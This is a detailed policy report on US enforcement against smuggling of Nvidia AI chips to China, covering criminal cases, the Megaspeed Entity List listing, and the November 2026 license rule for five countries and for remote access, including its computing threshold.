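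Tracing the payments worked in Houston because Hsu had to pay an American seller, so the money had to reach an American bank. Suppose an established company in Southeast Asia buys servers with its own money and resells them to a Chinese customer, who pays in yuan through two Chinese banks. US investigators would see a company paying for its own order. Even a dollar transfer between two foreign banks usually passes through a bank in the United States, but a payment in yuan or cash does not. Prosecutors can subpoena a foreign bank that holds an account at an American one, or ask a foreign government for help, but both can be slow. US financial tracing is likely to find less when the foreign middleman is bigger and more respectable.

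Payments can also be crimes in themselves. Money laundering usually means hiding the proceeds of a crime, but the federal statute also covers sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, even if the money was legally obtained before it left China. A laundering conviction also lets the government take property involved in the offense, which is called forfeiture. Losing the chips and the cash may hurt a smuggling business more than losing one straw buyer to prison. In Operation Gatekeeper, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

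### How investigators map the resellers

Investigators look for the other companies in a network by comparing purchase orders, shipping papers and company registers for a name, address or odd phrase that appears more than once.

In May 2025 agents searched federal export filings for the New York company that had shipped the relabeled boards. They found a series of "adapter" shipments, beginning on March 12, that were all declared as needing no license and had the product classification left blank. The filings named a Colorado company as the exporter. At its address the agents found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company, and they could not identify a valid bank account or any business activity for it. The contact person on the shipping papers worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

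In June the same agents tracked 85 older A100 chips, worth about $663,000, from Yuan's offices in Virginia to another New Jersey warehouse. Somebody had relabeled these chips too. The packing slip named a customer in Germany, and the packing list again gave the Colorado address. Registration documents showed that the Shenzhen employee had registered the German company at a German consulate in China, using a Chinese passport. This linked the German shipment to the Canadian ones before anybody had looked at a payment.

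This kind of matching can also mislead. Agents found a March bill of lading (a carrier's record of what it is transporting) for three pallets of "adapter groups" going to the Hong Kong firm. Fox concludes that the pallets held Nvidia chips because the false description was the same. That is a reasonable inference, but agents couldn't open the boxes to check because the pallets had already gone.

Journalists can do some of this work with public records. Ownership records list Wang Lei as the sole owner of Fortune Global, but The Wire China found evidence elsewhere that linked the company to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. Somebody had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described Fortune Global in a regulatory filing as a Shengda subsidiary.

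Export filings leave a large gap at the start of the chain. Lenovo sold to Hao Global inside the United States, so neither company had to file an export declaration for that sale. The first filing came later, from someone with a reason to lie. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises sellers to identify the end user even when the customer is an American company, and to consider asking for a signed certificate. But Hsu gave Lenovo false end users, and a certificate helps only if somebody contacts the company it names.

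BIS can get to know the few large distributors, which have compliance departments, years of records and a valuable relationship with Nvidia to protect. A small reseller may have one owner and no history, and if BIS starts asking questions, the owner can close the company and register another. Grunewald says quite a lot of smuggling is opportunistic. The owner of a legitimate trading company notices how profitable AI chips are and starts reselling them, so BIS may have nothing to find before the first illegal order.

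An example with made-up numbers shows why screening small resellers is hard. Suppose 1,000 of them start buying AI servers and ten are smuggling. A check for new companies with no track record catches eight of the ten, but it also flags a tenth of the honest ones, or 99 companies, so only about 7% of the flagged companies are smugglers. Suppose investigators then examine the payments of all 107 and find unexplained third-party money at 80% of the smugglers but only 2% of the honest firms. That leaves about eight companies, roughly three-quarters of them smugglers.

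The second check is much better because it rarely flags an honest firm. But it requires bank records, which investigators usually can't get for 107 companies just because they are new. They need a tip, a bank's report or a suspicious shipment to justify requesting them.

The New Jersey warehouse apparently had more than one supplier. Agents found bills of lading from a Massachusetts company that resells Nvidia chips on discarded packaging, and an invoice on a pallet listed an Australian buyer for 100 H200s. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, asked in The Wire China how many similar schemes exist. Hsu was a customer of one of the world's largest computer makers, but the network still operated for months.

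### Tampa, Los Angeles and the $300 million case

Three other prosecutions involved similar routes through Southeast Asia, but different kinds of evidence gave the defendants away.

In a Tampa case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. A company called Janford Realtor bought the chips, and prosecutors say it had never completed a real estate deal, according to EconoTimes. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two of the defendants received $3.89 million in wire transfers from Chinese accounts and exported 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped another 50 H200s before they were exported. A seller could have noticed the problem by asking why a property company needed hundreds of AI chips.

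In the Los Angeles case, ALX Solutions, the company that failed an end-use check, had more plausible paperwork. It listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and prosecutors acknowledge that shipments to either country didn't require a license then. But one invoice, for $28,453,855, named a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there couldn't confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the listed address, according to Pakistan Today's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*. The payments from China and Hong Kong gave prosecutors a better idea of who the real customers were.

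The largest of the three cases has the least public detail about how it was discovered. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the chips to the Chinese government, a more serious claim than prosecutors have made in the other cases here. The Pentagon inspector general's criminal investigators also took part in the announcement.

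Faisal names the company as Earthmade Computer and says that the servers went through Kuala Lumpur and that $176 million moved by wire. If that is right, the known transfers cover a little under 60% of the servers' value. The rest of the money may have moved by a route that investigators haven't found or haven't disclosed.

Tampa is the only one of the three cases that a careful seller could probably have stopped from its office. In the Los Angeles case, somebody had to visit an address in Singapore.

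### Charges, sentences and disputed evidence

Prosecutors usually combine several laws, because each requires them to prove something different.

| Law | Conduct it covers | Maximum prison term | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Willfully exporting without a required license, or conspiring to | 20 years | Yuan, Lui, the Los Angeles pair, the Tampa four |
| Smuggling, 18 U.S.C. § 554 | Knowingly sending goods out of the country illegally, or helping to | 10 years | Hsu, Gong, Tampa defendants |
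| Money laundering, 18 U.S.C. § 1956 | Includes moving money into the country to promote smuggling | 20 years | Tampa defendants |
| False export information, 13 U.S.C. § 305 | Knowingly filing a false declaration, or failing to file one | 5 years | Hsu |
| General conspiracy, 18 U.S.C. § 371 | Agreeing with others to commit a federal crime | 5 years | Gong |

The Export Control Reform Act also allows a fine of up to $1 million. The false-filing law has a much lower maximum, but it can be easier to use. Prosecutors need to show that the defendant knew the declaration was false, and a customs form that lists a box of Nvidia boards as "adapter" is good evidence of that. A court can't imprison a company, so Hao Global faces probation and a penalty of up to twice the gross gain from the offense.

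Actual sentences can be far below these limits. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national admitted in January to a conspiracy involving chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June to one year and one day for a similar conspiracy. Both descriptions fit one of the ALX defendants. If they refer to the ALX case, the sentence was about a twentieth of the 20-year maximum on the original charge, which is a weak deterrent when a single invoice can exceed $28 million.

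Hsu has agreed to cooperate and could receive a reduced sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court scheduled his sentencing for February 18, 2026, but later coverage of the case doesn't mention a sentence.

A judge has excluded key evidence in one of the five chip prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed, but the article doesn't identify the case or give the judge's reason. In the Houston case, Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and the two sides have disputed what prosecutors must hand to the defense. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips in the case. Lawyers for one defendant argued that records of Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence.

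In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to produce nonpublic White House material on the policy. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that Hoyt had indicated a refusal would justify dismissing the case. Prosecutors answered that the records were privileged and that nobody had licensed these exports in 2025, whatever the president decided later. Their second point seems legally right, since a policy change in December doesn't license exports made the previous spring. It may be less persuasive to a jury, which would have to convict two men over a chip the government has since agreed to sell.

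Hoyt withdrew the demand on June 15, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The trial was due to start that day, but Hoyt postponed it without setting a new date.

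## Megaspeed and the use of the Entity List against cloud providers

BIS can act against a foreign company on much less evidence than prosecutors in the Houston case need to persuade a jury. It can put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that nobody may supply with specified items without a license. On November 23, 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of the company as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The US government had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

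### From a gaming offshoot to a criminal investigation

Megaspeed was registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023, five months after the first US controls on AI chips, it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, became managing director. That November, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, took over all the shares. Liang also cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

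Those purchases could have been legal. Most were made before Southeast Asian buyers needed a license, and Megaspeed was allowed to rent the chips to Chinese customers over a network. Sending the chips to China would have broken the rules. The sales would also have needed a license if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Investigators therefore had to find out who controlled the company as well as where its servers were.

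The official chronology comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), dated November 16 and posted the next day. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as its chief executive.

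Liang says she was a director only from March through November 2023, so someone who checked only the company's directors in 2025 would probably have missed her.

News reports have described a gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and the chips in its data centers. The government has not published a count of either. 黃 (2026) notes in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that the joint statement gave no number of chips and no dollar value. The import figure still allows a rough check. If an eight-chip server costs about $350,000, then $4.6 billion buys about 13,000 servers, which would hold about 105,000 chips and draw some 130 megawatts at full load, before cooling. A company running that many servers should have leases and electricity bills consistent with that capacity.

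A shortfall wouldn't prove smuggling. Some of the money may have gone to networking equipment, some servers may have been in storage, and Megaspeed may have resold others to lawful buyers in the region. But the company should be able to produce records of any such purchases, storage or sales. The departments haven't disclosed what their officials found in June 2025.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. It also says Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025, and has no role there now. On November 12, 2026, it announced that an American law firm would inventory its chips and review its compliance. Tan Yong Pong, the chairman and chief executive, made the announcement. He is also the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, and Liang reports that his whereabouts are unclear. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address that month, it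 found an interior design firm there.

After the site check, the Justice Department took over the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments present this as the normal next step. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), however, summarizes reports in The New York Times and Bloomberg that Commerce's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025. Teter reportedly mentioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. Commerce officials told The New York Times that no senior official had instructed investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case.

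According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request. Such requests are common when prosecutors don't want a second agency questioning their witnesses. The newspapers' account could also be true, since Teter's contact could have come first and prompted the request. In their joint statement, the departments promised to correct "inaccurate information" but didn't mention Teter or the reported contact.

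### What the committee has to show

The Entity List dates from 1997, when BIS used it to warn exporters about buyers who might be helping to build weapons of mass destruction. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) added further grounds for listing and spelled out a company's right to ask for removal.

To add a company to the Entity List, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restated this standard in a rule published that October. American police law also uses the phrase about articulable facts in its test for briefly stopping someone on the street. The government can meet that test and still be wrong about the person, or the company,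 more often than not.

BIS based its rule on Megaspeed, Federal Register document 2026-23999, on a "significant risk" that the companies had taken part in diverting advanced chips or would do so in the future. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS made no finding that diversion had occurred and didn't identify any chips or sites. Liang quotes a harsher line from the filing, in which BIS describes the companies as "determined by the US government to be acting contrary to" American interests, but BIS puts much the same sentence in most of its listing rules.

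The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments have seats, and Treasury joins when the subject concerns it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a name, but removing a name or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. Three votes were therefore enough to list Megaspeed, with or without Treasury, and any participating department can block its removal.

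Any committee member can propose a listing. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the president. Commerce has a lot of influence because it chairs the committee and has the investigators, but it formally has no veto.

BIS lists companies without warning because Congress allows it to skip advance notice and public comment. This prevents a last-minute rush to buy. The Megaspeed rule took effect on November 23, the day BIS filed it, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). The Federal Register published it on November 25.

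The rule named seven companies. Three are in Singapore: Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. BIS listed three more under Malaysia and one under Thailand. 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026) reports that Malaysia recognizes only two of its three. One of the three is PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, which may explain the disagreement. Exporters check customers against the list by name and address, so some could miss a match if an entry is under the wrong country.

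A listed company can ask for removal by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. The reply is the final agency action, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 744.16 Procedure for requesting removal or modification*. The committee also reviews the whole list every year. Going to court is harder, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, though a company can still raise constitutional claims. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a judge to block its listing on a separate Pentagon blacklist by showing that the evidence was thin. That case didn't involve the same exemption, so it may not help Alibaba, which has promised to pursue all legal avenues for Apex.

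### What a listed cloud provider loses

Each of the seven entries requires a license for every item subject to the EAR, which includes all goods from the United States, even ordinary ones such as screwdrivers. BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, the user or a middleman, so the company can't lawfully order American servers for someone else without a license.

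The listing changed little immediately for the most powerful chips. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) had also imposed a license requirement on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand four days before BIS filed the listing. The listing covered a much wider range of goods, added a presumption of denial, and served as a public warning to resellers who had never seen Nvidia's private list.

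Being on the Entity List makes repairs harder, but probably not enough to shut down a data center. At the chip replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45% a year, a fleet of 105,000 chips would lose roughly 470 a year. After five years without spares, about 98% of the chips would still work. Cheaper parts could cause more trouble, because a failed power supply or network card can idle all eight chips in a server, though some of those parts have foreign substitutes outside US jurisdiction. Megaspeed could send a faulty board back to an American company, but the company would need a license to return it.

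Supplying software from the United States also counts as an export, so a paid software subscription, a private security patch or an engineer's technical instructions would need permission. The regulations generally don't cover software that anyone can download, so Megaspeed can probably keep using open-source tools and public drivers.

A listed provider can also keep running the chips it already has, because a listing isn't retroactive and gives BIS no power to seize hardware in Malaysia. If investigators showed that particular chips were exported illegally, a separate rule would forbid anyone who knew this from using, servicing, financing or storing them. But investigators would first have to identify those chips, and they would still need local officials to seize them.

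Customers face no direct ban on renting computing power from Megaspeed, because they receive the results of a calculation and send Megaspeed no goods. BIS does advise American companies to treat any dealings with a listed party as a red flag, and many would rather find another supplier than justify the dealings. Aging hardware may be a bigger commercial problem, since a provider that can't replace its H200s with much faster Blackwell chips will have trouble competing with one that can. A listed company could try to get around this by renting newer machines from an unlisted provider, because the list restricts the supply of items and a rented chip stays with its owner.

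The Entity List doesn't freeze bank accounts or forbid loans. But a bank has little reason to finance an order for American servers that a listed company can't receive. It also has to worry about servers that serve as collateral on older loans, because if Megaspeed defaulted, the bank might need a license to sell them, depending on the buyer. Megaspeed's business is to buy expensive machines and earn the money back over several years of rent, so lenders' reluctance could hurt it more than a shortage of spare parts.

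### Subsidiaries and successors

BIS had to name seven companies because a listing doesn't automatically extend to a company's affiliates. A supplier may deal with an unlisted subsidiary as long as the goods don't end up with the listed parent, although the connection is a red flag.

BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half of which was owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If two listed companies each owned 30% of a third, for example, the third would face the same restrictions without BIS naming it. If listed companies' combined stake was below 50%, a seller who knew of a listed shareholder had to look into it before going ahead.

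The United States suspended the rule after about six weeks, on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. So when BIS listed Megaspeed, the listing did not cover any subsidiary that BIS had overlooked or that Megaspeed set up later.

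Even if the rule were in force, it wouldn't catch a careful successor, because it extends only from a listed company to the companies it owns. If the people behind a listed firm started a new one with new shareholders and rehired the staff, no listed company would own any of the new firm. Moving the old chips there would need a license under the November rule, but somebody would have to notice the move. BIS can list the successor once the agency finds it. Even before then, a supplier breaks the rules if it sells to the new firm knowing that the firm is buying for the old one.

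Companies can also change their names easily. BIS recorded "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singapore and the Thai Megaspeed companies, which helps investigators recognize a name the business has used before, but they still have to discover any new one.

### Inspur and Apex

BIS had already seen that listing a parent company can miss much of its business. In March 2023 it listed Inspur Group, one of China's biggest server and cloud companies, for seeking American goods to support China's military modernization. The entry didn't cover the subsidiaries that build and sell most of Inspur's servers. BIS added six of them in March 2025, including one in Taiwan, saying they had helped develop supercomputers for the military. *Exports restricted to 82 more entities* describes the larger round of listings that included them, which BIS made partly to limit China's access to high-performance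 computing for military use.

Suppliers could therefore legally deal with the subsidiaries for two years. The Affiliates Rule might not have prevented this, because Inspur Group owned only about a third of its main server maker, Inspur Electronic Information.

That company's accounts are some of the best public evidence of what the listings did. The effect is hard to see in them, and the listings clearly didn't cripple the company. Its revenue fell about 5% in 2023, then rose by roughly three-quarters in 2024 to about 115 billion yuan. In the first half of 2025, which included the first three months after its own listing, revenue was up about 90% on the year before. We can't tell from these figures how Inspur would have done without the listings, because Chinese companies were spending heavily on AI, and Inspur may have had American chips in stock and could sell machines with Chinese ones.

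The Entity List restrictions on Inspur didn't extend to its American affiliate, Aivres, a California server company that Inspur partly owns. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecommunications company, for a Shanghai AI firm to use remotely. The Entity List covers foreign parties, so Aivres wasn't on it, and the Indonesian company wasn't listed either. Renting the chips to the Shanghai firm didn't require a license at the time.

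Liang describes Apex as an Alibaba-owned company that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of the Malaysian companies named in the same rule. If Apex's main role was to provide money, BIS has targeted a financier as well as the company that ran the data centers. That makes sense, because someone had to pay for billions of dollars of hardware. But a bar on receiving American goods is an odd penalty for a lender, which may not need any.

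It also changes little about Apex's own access to advanced chips. Because its group is headquartered in China, Apex already needed a license for those chips wherever it bought them. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. BIS didn't name Alibaba in the rule or list the parent, and other Alibaba companies can still buy uncontrolled American goods. Any effect of the listing will probably be on other financiers, who now know that funding a suspect cloud company can get them listed too. Nobody published evidence of this in the first two weeks, and it would be hard to observe because banks rarely announce the loans they decline.

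### Nvidia and the Senate

Nvidia was both a witness and an interested party in the Megaspeed case. Commerce depended on it for sales records, and its decision not to sell to Megaspeed was the only known restriction on the firm until the listing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, which raised the question of whether Nvidia had judged Megaspeed as strictly as it would another customer. He resigned after admitting to affairs, including that one. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board brought him back less than two weeks later, a few hours before BIS posted the listing. Nobody has published evidence that the relationship affected a sale.

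Nvidia's public statements have drawn as much attention. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that month, but the departments didn't give the day, so Huang may have spoken first. When the investigation became public in October 2025, Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. By then Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list for four months. A company can stop sales as a precaution without having found anything, but an investor who read the October statement wouldn't have guessed that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. A shareholder lawsuit now cites what Nvidia said about Megaspeed.

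Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, on December 3. Members of both parties questioned him about smuggling, the sales to Megaspeed and the relationship, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called the hearing the start of a "quest for facts" and said that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the subject. Such a demand would make it very hard for Nvidia to excuse destroying records later, though it wouldn't require the company to hand any over.

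Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors, and "perhaps" to regulators. She also asked why the government had let Nvidia put its profits ahead of national security, which is partly a question for the Commerce Department. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that another Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had already challenged the department over its handling of restrictions on Megaspeed.

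The senators could establish facts that the joint statement left out. Nvidia's correspondence should show what Teter asked for in August 2025 and whom he named. Comparing Nvidia's sales records with Megaspeed's inventory would give the first real measure of how many chips, if any, are missing.

### The delay from 2024 to 2026

BIS had good reasons to wait at first. Megaspeed would have learned from a 2024 listing that Commerce was watching, while investigators still needed to find out who its customers were and where its servers went. A company that suspects nothing keeps its records and goes on using the same suppliers and bank accounts. A mistaken listing can also ruin a business, and a single department can block the company's removal from the list.

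The argument for secrecy became much weaker in June 2025. By then, agents had visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, so the company knew about the investigation. BIS presumably also had more than enough "specific and articulable facts" to allege a risk, which is all it alleged 17 months later. If BIS learned something decisive in between, it left that out of the rule.

The no-sell list made waiting less harmful, but it bound only Nvidia. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with servers in stock could still sell them to Megaspeed without a license. Bloomberg's import total averages about $144 million a month. If resellers kept supplying Megaspeed at just a tenth of that rate from June 2025 until the listing, it would have received another $245 million worth of hardware, or about 700 servers. Nobody has shown that this happened, though the import total covers the first five months after Nvidia's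 decision.

Short of a public listing, BIS can write to particular companies and tell them that they need a license to supply a particular customer. The eCFR's *PART 744* requires a company that receives such a letter to stop even a shipment already on its way. BIS used one in August 2022 to halt Nvidia's sales of its best chips to China, weeks before it published the general rule. Letters to Nvidia, the main server builders and the few big distributors would have covered most of Megaspeed's likely suppliers, though not small resellers. BIS doesn't have to publish these letters, so it may have sent some about Megaspeed.

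The best public justification for the later delay is that the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause. Prosecutors may have feared that a listing would frighten off witnesses or strain their cooperation with Singapore, which was conducting its own investigation. But any other member of the committee that decides on listings could have proposed Megaspeed. According to 吳's summary, the Financial Times reported that Commerce had held the listing back.

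Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List on November 10, the day after The New York Times reported on the stalled inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The government then acted quickly. The joint statement came six days later and the listing a week after that, so it's hard to believe that the evidence had only just become sufficient.

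The December 8 charges against Shuwei Shao, Megaspeed's alleged financier, help justify the wait, because they show that prosecutors were building a case connected to the company. But the new indictment doesn't charge Megaspeed itself.

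## The November 2026 license rule for five countries and for remote access

Four days before it listed Megaspeed, BIS tightened its rules on advanced AI chips. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States. They also need a license to send them to any overseas data center that they know will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies over a network.

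This is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that BIS used its powers under the 2018 export control statute to issue all 132 pages without advance notice. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), officials say that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it didn't write.

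The rule came out as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents the rule as the Commerce Department's hurried attempt to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The press release suggests that the White House and Treasury may instead have lost patience with Commerce. Either way, BIS has to run a licensing system that others designed.

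### Renting chips before the rule

For years, renting a chip to a Chinese company didn't count as an export. BIS took that position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company in Shanghai that couldn't lawfully buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

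One exception was a May 2025 warning from BIS that suppliers might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese customers' military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training models for ordinary commercial use remained legal.

In Wiley's view, the new rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. The rule restricts the chips instead of the rental. BIS has clear authority over a chip when somebody ships it abroad or puts it to a new use in a foreign country, and the rule makes certain rentals a reason to require a license in those cases. The rule seems to leave a gap inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to a data center in Texas isn't an export, so a Chinese company that rents chips there appears to fall outside the rule.

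### Licenses for the five countries

Anyone who exports an advanced chip to one of the five countries, reexports it there or transfers it within one of them now needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, which will be useful if smugglers move their business to other countries.

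The rule also covers sales within any one of the five countries, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur now needs a license even to sell its servers to another Malaysian company.

The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. For a Microsoft data center in Malaysia, BIS will therefore receive reports afterwards instead of requiring permission in advance. That is reasonable for a company with a large American business to lose, but less reassuring for a small one, since the buyer at the start of Operation Gatekeeper was a company in Houston.

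The country requirement should also make smuggling easier to prosecute. In the Los Angeles case, the declared destinations didn't require a license, so prosecutors had to show that the chips were really meant for China. If somebody repeated those shipments today without a license, exporting the chips to Singapore would itself be a violation. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the exporter acted willfully, but they wouldn't have to trace the chips beyond Singapore.

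The rule also gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain foreign designers isn't restricted. It formally rescinds the worldwide licensing framework of January 2025, which BIS never enforced.

### Chips for data centers with Chinese customers

The remote-access requirement is in a new section of the regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a license if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places also count. Johnson counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea, but China is the one with a large AI industry. BIS will review applications case by case.

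Operators can't stay under the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company has two buildings in Johor, each with 500 H100s serving Chinese customers. Each building provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but if the two are linked, their combined 15.8 million is over it. Most large cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so the rule's reach depends heavily on how closely sites must be connected to count as linked.

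The requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. Say a Thai operator buys 1,000 H100s for local customers, loses those customers a year later and wants to rent the chips to a company from Shenzhen. That change of use is an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license first, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. This is probably the most important part of the section, because the operator knows who its customers are and the exporter often doesn't.

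Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a threat to cut off new chips that is milder than a fine for using the old ones. But the deadline is tight, because BIS's procedures give the government up to 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applied on the first day might get its answer on the last.

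Commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show a user, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But some companies that need recommender systems also train large AI models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, for example, could use the same chips for either. An operator that relies on the exemption will need some way to know what its customer is running, and cloud customers generally dislike being monitored.

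### How many chips the threshold allows

To turn the threshold into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

N = 12,000,000 / TPP per chip

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so N is about 758, and a 759th chip would put the data center over the limit. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 by Nvidia's figures, so only 333 fit under the limit. The middle row of the table uses 21,000 TPP, the ceiling that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026 for chips it will consider licensing for China itself.

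| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 |
| Fastest chip under the January ceiling | Just under 21,000 | 572 | 72 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Ninety-five servers would draw roughly one megawatt, which is small for an AI data center. Chinese customers could use about 15% of the chips at a site with 5,000 H100s before the operator needed a license, or less than 7% at a site with 5,000 B200s. Unless BIS raises the limit, it will cover fewer and fewer chips as they get faster.

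The threshold still leaves room for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same TPP. That would take about five months on 758 chips. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing, so the threshold should hinder a company trying to train one of them much more than a company content to be two years behind.

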